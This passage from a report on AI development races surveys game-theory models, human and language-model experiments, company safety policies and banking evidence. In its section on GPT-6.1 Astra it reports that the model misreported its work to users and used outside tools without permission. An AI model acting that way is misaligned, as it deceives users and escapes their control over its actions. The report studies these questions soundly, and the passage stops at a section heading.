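This model gives a reason to doubt that adding a second firm is always harmful. A lone firm whose profits grew at a rate of 2 would race at any hazard below 1, because no rival would be reducing its gains. At a hazard of 0.7, a lone firm would therefore race, while two firms might pace themselves. This comparison assumes that a lone firm would gain as much from its own progress as a competing firm does, which may be wrong if the lone firm's customers cannot switch to another firm.

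Hidden progress matters most at moderate hazards, where pacing holds only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. In the illustration, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest delay at which pacing still holds. Greater danger makes cooperation easier here, but it does not slow deployment in Tan's model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay before rivals find out that a firm is racing. Their results on pacing cover only two firms. With more firms, each would have to watch several others, and one firm racing in secret could be enough to end the arrangement.

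### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two self-interested states would stop developing superintelligence. Each state can pause or race. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

The result depends on C, the cost of losing control divided by the value of winning safely. If losing safely is worth nothing, C is the inverse of Polborn's v, so a C of 2 is the same as a v of 0.5. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give this pattern:

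| Cost of losing control (C) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

Because the middle range is wide, trust can determine the outcome even when catastrophe is several times as bad as victory is good. If the states are less certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, cutting corners is less likely to determine who wins, and the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

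The result also depends on how evenly matched the two states are. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races, because its best chance to catch up is to cut corners while the leader pauses.

Roussel and colleagues think two players are a reasonable simplification for now, because so few states have the necessary computing power and talent. Based on the 2013 race model, they expect that a moratorium would be rational in fewer circumstances if there were more players. Polborn's result would suggest the opposite, but neither Roussel and colleagues nor Polborn has tested this conjecture in a model of a moratorium with three or more states.

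### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 race model, developers can be more dangerous when they know how close their rivals are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to that model, so the state with the better technology doesn't always win. A number m measures how decisive a lead is.

If capabilities are public, two states that are far apart have less reason to cut corners, while two that are close have more. In one example, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones only when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is above 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%, on a scale where full precautions set a state back by 1. In less decisive races, making capabilities public reduces the risk compared with each state knowing only its own.

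The paper compares this with historical races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, hoping to make the United States give up. American officials believed they were behind and built missiles faster. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, in contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because each race had other causes.

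Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's safety choices matter. If both states contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about anyone's capabilities take up to 45% fewer precautions than when only the winner's choice counts, because each state gets less protection from its own care. The formal results cover two states, though Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that safety falls as the number of states rises.

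In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on how much each firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. Strong doubts keep both firms racing until disaster, but with moderate doubts, stopping at once and racing forever can both be equilibria. Faster news of a rival stopping can do harm at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping itself. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news is fast enough.

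Fudenberg and Koh analyse this kind of distrust between two firms. If a firm thought that each rival independently had a 10% chance of never stopping, it would put the chance of facing at least one such rival at 10% in a race of two, 34% in a race of five and 61% in a race of ten. So even if extra developers reduce the temptation to cut corners, they may make it harder for everyone to stop.

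## How rivalry leads developers to take bigger gambles

Besides cutting corners, a developer can try to win a race by choosing a plan whose results vary more, even if they are no better on average. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who can pursue either a conventional project with predictable returns or a risky one with the same expected returns. If the researcher is paid in proportion to results, both projects have the same expected pay. If only the best researcher is paid, the risky project is often more attractive, because a researcher who comes a close second earns nothing, just like one who comes last.

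This incentive acts directly on the spread of outcomes. It can make each developer's results more extreme while leaving the average alone.

### A casino where only first place counts

*Choosing Fair Lotteries to Defeat the Competition* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies a game in which N players each start with b chips. Each player places one fair bet, which can be any lottery that leaves them with b chips on average and never less than zero. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins, and the chips are worthless afterwards.

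Suppose two players have 10 chips each, can make any fair bet, and win by ending with more chips than the other. Not betting is a poor strategy. If one player keeps their 10 chips, the other can choose a lottery that pays 11 chips with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing, and will win 91% of the time. The first player could respond with a lottery that has a 9/11 chance of paying 12 chips and a 2/11 chance of paying one, which would win 83% of the time. At least one player can always improve their odds by switching lotteries until both choose one in which every amount from 0 to 20 is equally likely.

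With N players, there is one equilibrium in which everybody chooses the same lottery. In it, a player's chance of ending up with x chips or fewer is

F(x) = (x/(Nb))^(1/(N − 1)), for x between 0 and Nb.

A player with x chips wins if all N − 1 rivals have fewer, which happens with probability F(x)^(N − 1) = x/(Nb). Because this probability is proportional to x and every fair lottery averages b chips, any fair lottery that stays between 0 and Nb wins with probability 1/N. Chips beyond Nb don't improve the chance of winning, because Nb is already enough to win. So no player can gain by changing its bet.

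The variance follows from another way of writing the lottery. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and pay out Nb × u^(N − 1). The average of u^k is 1/(k + 1), so the average payout is b and the average squared payout is N²b²/(2N − 1). Subtracting b² gives

variance = b²(N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

The winner's result is x or less only if all N results are, which has probability F(x)^N. The same method shows that the winner's average result is N²b/(2N − 1).

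| With b = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's average result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of each player's result | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.78 | 4.26 |
| Each player's median result | 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a given player ends below 0.1 | 5% | 18% | 38% | 60% |
| Winner's average result | 1.33 | 1.80 | 2.78 | 5.26 |

With ten players, most end up with almost nothing. Beating nine rivals takes a very high result, and because each player's average has to stay at b, a player can get a chance of a very high result only by accepting more low ones. Suppose nine rivals all used the two-player lottery, with results anywhere from 0 to 2b. A player who kept b chips would beat all nine only once in 512 contests, but would win half the time by betting everything on double or nothing.

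In this model, a lone developer wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to gamble. The first rival raises each developer's variance from 0 to 0.33, and every later rival adds about 0.5 more. The tenth developer therefore widens the spread at least as much as the second, whereas in most race models the first rival causes the most harm.

### What the players can bet

In the table, every newcomer brings its own chips. If the players instead divide a fixed total, each has less to gamble with as N grows. With a total of 1, the variance of each player's result is 0.083 for two players, peaks at 0.089 for three and falls to 0.043 for ten. The variance of the winner's result still rises, but only from 0.056 with two players to 0.080 with ten. Breaking up a large company should therefore widen the spread much less than the arrival of new companies with their own money would.

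*A Game of Random Variables* (Hulko and Whitmeyer, 2017) studies the same contest with results limited to a scale from 0 to 1. If a player's average result is more than 1/N, where N is the number of players, that player puts some probability on a perfect score. As more players join, each moves towards an all-or-nothing bet between 0 and 1. For an average of 0.5, the paper's formulas give a variance of 0.08 with two players, 0.17 with three and 0.23 with five. With ten players it is almost 0.25, the variance of a coin toss between the worst result and the best.

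A minimum standard also encourages gambling. A new product may be worthless unless it beats the best one already on sale, so Wagman and Conitzer add a rule that a player must reach some minimum to win. If the minimum is twice a player's budget, each player ends up with nothing 62% of the time when there are two players and 82% of the time when there are ten. A newcomer to AI faces a similar minimum if customers ignore models that fall short of the frontier.

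Ignorance about rivals can instead remove the incentive to gamble. Suppose two players each know only that the other's budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum. Wagman and Conitzer show that neither then gains by gambling, because the rival's budget is already as unpredictable as a lottery. With a third player, gambling can help again. If two rivals don't gamble, a player with half the maximum budget would beat both 25% of the time by not gambling either, but 50% of the time by going double or nothing.

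### Leaders and laggards

A player takes a bigger gamble when its rival has a larger budget. Suppose one player has 4 chips and the other has 10. In equilibrium, the weaker player first stakes everything on a 40% chance of reaching 10 chips. If that succeeds, both have 10 chips, and each plays the usual lottery between 0 and 20. The weaker player ends up with nothing 60% of the time and wins the contest 20% of the time. The variance of its result is 37, compared with 5 if its rival also had 4 chips. The stronger player bets as it would against a rival with 10 chips.

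In a longer race, players can change their bets as they go. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one, as a losing sports team does late in a match. The laggard may also choose a different research path from the leader's so that the two don't succeed and fail together. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, find the same pattern when patient players are far apart. They also give a condition under which both players take risks while the race is close, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. That case may be more relevant to the companies trading the lead at the end of 2026.

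Developers that are behind may even accept gambles that make them worse off on average. Suppose a developer is two steps behind the leader, and a risky method has a 10% chance of moving it forward three steps and a 90% chance of moving it back one. The developer would lose 0.6 steps on average, but if steady work would only preserve the gap, the risky method is its best hope of taking the lead.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) analyses a contest between a leader and a follower, who each choose between a safe option and a risky one. The follower gives up if it falls too far behind. Until then it always takes the risky option, however poor the odds, though worse odds make it give up sooner. The leader usually plays safe if the risky option offers slower progress on average. If the risky option is slightly faster on average, the leader takes it when the follower is close to giving up, hoping to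 force it out.

These three models have two players each. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, allow more than two and find that all players start by taking as much risk as possible. In the final period, only the leader might cut its risk to protect its position, depending on the size of its lead. A race has only one leader however many developers join, so each new entrant usually means one more developer with a reason to gamble, at least until that developer drops out.

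### How unequal the prizes are

The temptation to gamble depends on how much better first place is than second. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) models a contest in which players choose, at a cost, both how well they perform on average and how much their results vary. When more of a fixed amount of prize money goes to the top places, average performance rises and results become riskier. The proof assumes, among other things, that further improvements don't become more expensive as performance rises.

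Suppose three players compete for a prize, and the rules change from giving the winner two-thirds and the runner-up one-third to giving the winner everything. If a player's cost is proportional to its performance, Whitmeyer's equations show that the change produces a mean-preserving spread in performance, with the same average but 2.4 times the variance. If cost instead rises with the square root of performance, the change raises average performance by 35% and quadruples the variance.

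Whitmeyer varies the prizes rather than the number of players, but the result still matters for judging how the number of developers affects outcomes. Second place in AI currently pays quite well, since several companies sell their models at once. If developers came to believe that the first to build much more powerful AI would get nearly all the rewards, they could start taking larger gambles even if no new developer entered.

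In Whitmeyer's model, each firm also aims for an earlier breakthrough than a planner would choose for it. If a rival would have made the same discovery a month later, the first firm wins the whole prize even though society gets the discovery only a month sooner. The planner weighs the costs of research against the benefits of discovery, but the model leaves out any danger from the discovery itself, which would give the planner another reason to wait.

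### Too much risk or too little?

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether a contest for first place leads competitors to take too much risk, mainly because bold research can be good for society. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine and people use only the best vaccine, nine failures do little harm.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) explains how firms can gamble too much. In one example, the quality of one firm's project is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 5. Its rival can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average of 4.5. The firm with the better product earns that product's value, and society benefits only from that product.

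If the rival chooses the wider range, its expected earnings rise by 0.28, but the better of the two products improves by only 0.22 on average. The remaining 0.06 comes from the first firm, which now sometimes loses when it has an especially good product. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the rival would choose it even though society would be better off without it.

Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, likewise conclude that patent races are never too safe, and may be too risky, when discovery dates are distributed symmetrically around the average. But Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, find that the gap between what firms choose and what society wants depends on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is and how much people dislike risk.

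Wagman and Conitzer find that players can take too little risk. A planner who wanted the best result to be as high as possible on average, and didn't mind uncertainty, would give each player a tiny chance of an enormous result. This could bring the winner's average close to Nb, which is 10b with ten players, but competition achieves only 5.26b. The players have no reason to take more risk, because the prize is the same however much they win by. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the winner keeps the full value of a better result, so this limit on risk-taking doesn't apply.

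Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, also finds too little risk-taking, using a contest model of product innovation. Färnstrand Damsgaard, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2016), in *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects*, argue that entrepreneurs choose risky projects, but not risky enough ones.

Even if society would benefit from more bold projects, it might not need more companies, because one company can run many projects. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, discuss an earlier result that when firms sell identical products and undercut one another on price, the total number of projects is the same however many firms there are. They show that this result fails under some other forms of competition, so the number of firms can matter, but it is a poor measure of how many gambles are being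 taken.

### When a bad draw hurts everybody

All these disputes are about research in which a failed project mainly hurts whoever chose it. Some gambles in AI are like that. A developer might spend most of its computing power on an untested design instead of improving one that works. If the design fails, the developer has a weak model and loses customers. The arguments for bold research apply to this choice about as well as they do to vaccines.

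Other gambles put everyone at risk, not just the developer. A developer could let its AI design the next model with little human checking, which might usually save months but occasionally produce a system that nobody can control. It could also skip a round of tests before giving a model access to important computer systems. These decisions resemble a choice of variance, because the developer accepts a small chance of a terrible result in return for better results the rest of the time.

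The next table shows how much this matters by keeping the lotteries from the casino game and changing only the rule for which result decides the outcome for the world. When the first result to arrive decides, how early it arrives is assumed to be unrelated to how good it is.

| What decides the outcome (b = 1) | | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | Mean | 1.33 | 1.80 | 2.78 | 5.26 |
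| | Variance | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 8.01 |
| First to arrive | Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Variance | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.78 | 4.26 |
| Average result | Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Variance | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Worst result | Mean | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| | Variance | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

If developers behave the same however many there are, averaging their results narrows the spread as more of them join. Under rivalry, the spread widens because each developer gambles more, which outweighs the effect of averaging. If the first developer to arrive determines the outcome, extra developers widen the spread without changing the mean. If the worst result determines it, extra developers make a bad outcome nearly certain, so the variance shrinks.

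Wagman and Conitzer also assume that nobody can end up below zero. Without this rule, a player with 10 chips could accept a 1% chance of owing 980 in return for a 99% chance of having 20. A rival could then beat that player by risking an even larger debt, and so on without limit, so the game would have no equilibrium. An AI company can lose only what it owns, but its mistakes could cause other people much larger losses. A bet that only breaks even on average when everyone's losses are counted can therefore be profitable on average for the company.

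A catastrophe would also hurt the company's own staff and owners, which should restrain them, but perhaps not enough. On Polborn's scale, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. Suppose that winning is worth 0.5, and that one developer in a race between evenly matched developers is considering a gamble that would raise its chance of winning to 90% if it didn't cause a catastrophe. If the others take no such risks, the developer would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 14% with one rival and up to 28% with nine. A planner who didn't care which developer won, and expected the same benefits from any winner, would accept no added risk.

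In Polborn's model, by contrast, extra rivals usually weaken the temptation to take slightly more risk. But a developer with many rivals gives up less by taking a large gamble, because its chance of winning is already low (only 10% with nine equal rivals). Whether more developers make each one more reckless may therefore depend on whether the available risks are small or large.

The casino game probably exaggerates the effect, because real developers must choose from a limited number of research plans rather than from every possible lottery. A plan with more variable results may also be worse on average, and developers care about more than winning. But the basic incentive to gamble exists whenever a developer has two plans with different variances and the reward for coming first is large enough.

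## What experiments, AI companies and banks show

Race models predict that rivalry tempts developers to cut corners on safety, and contest models predict that it tempts them to gamble. Nobody can test these predictions by rerunning AI development with a different number of companies, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which people race for small sums of money, the promises and decisions of AI companies, and the history of banking, where economists have studied competition and risk for decades.

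### Two people in a race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5.

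Unsafe development also paid better in the short run. Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose safe and the other unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

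Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows what these rules imply for players who make the same choice in all nine rounds, and what participants did from the second round on.

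| | Maximum 10% | Maximum 60% | Maximum 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings if both are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Expected earnings if both are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe player's expected earnings against a safe player | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe player's earnings against an unsafe player | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe choices in the experiment | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

With a maximum of 10%, always choosing unsafe earns a player more whatever the other player does. With a maximum of 60% or 90%, a player who must pick one option for the whole race does best by matching the other, and both would much prefer to match on safe. Participants still chose unsafe more than half the time.

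One reason may be that choosing unsafe occasionally can raise a player's expected earnings even when choosing it often does not. Suppose one player always chooses safe and the other chooses unsafe only once in nine rounds. The second player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback when the maximum chance is 90%. Its expected earnings are 99 units, compared with 59 if it had chosen safe in every round.

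Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected fewer unsafe choices with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and expected people's appetite for risk, measured with separate gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later. Its higher rate of unsafe choices is statistically significant.

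The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the other player's previous move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe were 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen unsafe. This result came from exploring the data, not from testing a registered prediction, but the effect is large. It suggests that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had chosen safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

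One difficulty is that unsafe choices are faster, so people who prefer them tend to end up in front. The data therefore mix the effect of position on choices with the effect of choices on position. They give limited support to the contest models' prediction that those who are behind take more risks.

The experiment did not directly test the effect of N, because every participant had exactly one rival. It also left out the hazard externality, since one player's setback did not reduce the other's earnings. A version in which one player's setback wiped out every player's earnings would be closer to the race models, and running it with one, two, three and five players would test those models directly.

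### Language models with more than one rival

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. In races between two players, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe choices 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for humans. None of the seven models was among the most capable at the end of 2026.

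People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did. A computer program sorted the players' histories into eleven patterns, and the human players showed all eleven. Every run of Claude Opus 5 and 93% of the runs of Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two of them. If developers handed decisions about speed and safety to copies of the same AI, the developers' mistakes might therefore become more correlated.

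The study also varied the number of players, but only from three to five and with two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself. Each combination of model, group size and maximum risk had ten races, for a total of 180.

| Number of players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

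Neither model became steadily more or less reckless as the number of players grew. The two models differed by at least 60 percentage points at every group size, while group size changed either model's result by at most 11 points.

Pham and colleagues warn that these figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. When everyone chooses safe, each player earns 1 unit per round with two players, a third of a unit with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 units with five.

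The incentive to choose unsafe also grows with the number of players. If the maximum chance of a setback is 60% and all the other players always choose safe, a player in a two-player game can expect 49 units from always choosing unsafe and 59 from always choosing safe. With three players, the expected payoffs are 46 for unsafe and 36 for safe, and with five they are 44 and 18. A player who understood these incentives should become more willing to choose unsafe as N rises. At this level of risk, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 18% of the time with three players, 30% with four and 21% with five.

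GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option between 50% and 58% of the time against one rival, depending on the maximum risk, and 84% of the time against two. The third player may have caused this increase, but the races came from separate batches of tests, without a matched two-player group, so other differences could also explain it.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Instructions that described a company's executive as fond of risk instead of cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

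Human players don't follow the theory closely either. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which strategies that earn more become more common. If earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, the simulation predicts, in Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, 99% unsafe choices at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The actual figures for people were 64%, 56% and 56%. The simulation matches people's choices best when earnings have very little influence. This is a reason for caution about race models that assume developers calculate their best choice exactly, although companies with expert staff may calculate better than people playing for £2.

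### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The written policies of AI companies show that they expect competition to affect their precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

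Anthropic similarly wrote in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

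The argument for such provisions is strongest when one company's release gives everyone access to a dangerous capability. If anyone can already use a rival's model to help design a weapon, withholding a similar model achieves little. The argument is weaker for accidents that start inside each company. If a rival might lose control of its AI, a second company that runs the same risk still makes such an accident more likely overall, unless the rival is almost certain to fail anyway.

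The number of developers also matters when companies' safety policies let them relax their rules in response to rivals, because any one rival can trigger such a provision. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, a company with two rivals has a 19% chance of being free to relax its own rules, and a company with eight rivals has a 57% chance. If it does relax them, it could in turn satisfy the condition in another company's policy.

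There is some evidence that competition has already shortened testing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, and shorter tests aren't necessarily worse.

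### When OpenAI held a model back

In September 2026, OpenAI also did the opposite of what a simple race model would predict by cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a new model on safety grounds.

The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was more often dishonest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

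In another example from that year, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability and so needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI also said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which covers the company's response to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A pause in training can set a company back more than a cancelled release, because it can delay every later model too.

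These decisions show that a company with close rivals sometimes holds back. But OpenAI may have lost fairly little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it gave up a few weeks while it was at or near the front. The case is therefore compatible with the contest models, in which a leader is usually more careful than a laggard.

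Safety and profit were also largely aligned, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or uses their accounts without permission. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

Cancelling the release didn't stop OpenAI from competing either. It said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected them to be even more capable. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". In the same post, it proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, partly because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals.

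### The missing comparison

To learn how competition affected the GPT-6.1 decision, we would need to see what OpenAI would have decided with the same model and test results but a different number of rivals. Without that comparison, the case is compatible with competition having had no effect, or with competition having pushed OpenAI to build such a model too quickly in the first place.

A single case should therefore change people's minds only slightly. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. According to the first, competition is so strong that a leading company would cancel a model like this 20% of the time. According to the second, competition is weaker and the company would cancel 40% of the time. After learning of the cancellation, that person should lower the probability of the first view from 50% to 33%.

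The cases that become public are also a biased sample. A company has more reason to announce that it cancelled an unsafe model than that it released one after a hurried test. Leaks may be biased the other way, because employees go to journalists when they are worried. Companies' explanations are also hard to trust, because blaming a rival is a convenient excuse for abandoning a promise that is expensive to keep.

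Comparing 2025 with 2026 doesn't help much in isolating the effect of the number of companies, because the leading group hardly changed. Meanwhile, models became far more capable, governments intervened more and security incidents attracted more attention, and any of these changes could have made companies more or less cautious. The policies show that several companies consider their rivals' behaviour relevant to their own safeguards, but not how much less careful a company becomes when it gains another rival.

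Better evidence would come from a sudden change in the number of competitors that was unrelated to how dangerous their products were. There is no clean example in AI yet, but there is one in banking.

### Banks with something to lose

Governments have long worried that competition makes banks reckless. Michael Keeley gave the classic explanation in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). A bank's franchise value is what its future profits are worth to its owners, who lose that value if the bank fails. Competition reduces those profits, so the owners have less to lose by taking risks.

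Suppose a bank can earn a safe 10 this year or take a gamble with an equal chance of earning 30 and going bankrupt. Deposit insurance covers the depositors' losses, so if the bank fails, its owners lose only the franchise value, F. The safe choice is worth 10 + F to them and the gamble is worth 15 + F/2, so the gamble is worth more if F is below 10. A bank with a franchise value of 20 will make the safe choice, but if new competitors cut that value to 5, it will gamble, even if a failure would cost the insurer far more than the bank could win.

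Keeley used this to explain why American banks failed so much more often in the 1980s than in earlier decades, when restrictions on competition had protected their profits. Among large banking companies, those with more market power held more capital in reserve. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors considered them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò argued for the opposite effect in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that banks don't directly control most of the risk they face, because their borrowers decide how to use the money. When few banks compete, they charge more interest, which encourages borrowers to take more risks.

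For example, suppose a business borrows 100 and repays nothing if its project fails. A cautious project has a 95% chance of paying 130, and a risky one has an 80% chance of paying 134. At 5% interest, the business can expect 23.75 from the cautious project and 23.2 from the risky one, so it chooses the cautious one. At 12%, the figures are 17.1 and 17.6, so it chooses the risky one. The higher rate raises the chance of default from 5% to 20%. More competition between banks would bring the rate down and make the loans safer.

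David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two sides in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). Cheaper loans are less likely to default, but they bring in less interest from the borrowers who repay, and that interest covers the bank's losses. Suppose a bank pays its depositors 2% and loses 40% of the value of any loan that defaults. It breaks even with 12.5% of its loans in default if it charges 8% interest, but with only 4.5% in default if it charges 4%.

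In their model, the risk of bank failure often follows a U-shape as the number of banks grows. Going from one bank to a few makes failure less likely, because borrowers become more careful. With many banks, further competition makes failure more likely, because profits become too thin to absorb losses. The U-shape depends on defaults being imperfectly correlated. If all borrowers defaulted together, there would be no interest payments to cover the losses, and only Boyd and De Nicolò's effect would remain.

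This is roughly the reverse of Polborn's result for AI, where adding a second developer increases the danger and adding more usually reduces it. The results differ mainly because a lone bank in the U-shaped case has risky customers, while a lone developer in Polborn's model has nothing to gain from taking risks.

### What the bank data say

Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek collected 598 estimates from 31 studies for *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016). Together, the estimates suggested almost no relationship between competition and stability, even after corrections for journals' preference for striking results. How researchers measured competition and stability systematically affected their results.

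Competition can matter even when its average effect is near zero. A straight line fitted to a U-shaped relationship can come out flat, and harmful effects in some countries can cancel helpful ones in others. In *Bank Competition and Stability* (2013), Thorsten Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens found that the effect of competition differed greatly between countries. It increased banks' fragility more where deposit insurance was more generous, as Keeley's explanation would predict.

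The cleanest evidence comes from nineteenth-century US banks. A national bank needed at least $50,000 in capital to open in a town of up to 6,000 people, but $100,000 in a slightly larger one. When a new census counted more than 6,000 people in a town, opening a bank there became harder, while existing banks could carry on as before. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck compared towns on either side of the limit in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (2022). Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew faster, but banks also took more risks and were more likely to fail.

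This study comes close to the comparison that is missing for AI, because similar towns faced different barriers to entry for a reason unrelated to how their banks behaved. It covers a period before federal deposit insurance and the Federal Reserve, so modern safety nets can't explain the result. Its findings are stronger evidence than most of the 598 estimates, though they concern small-town banks more than a century ago.

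### How far banks resemble AI developers

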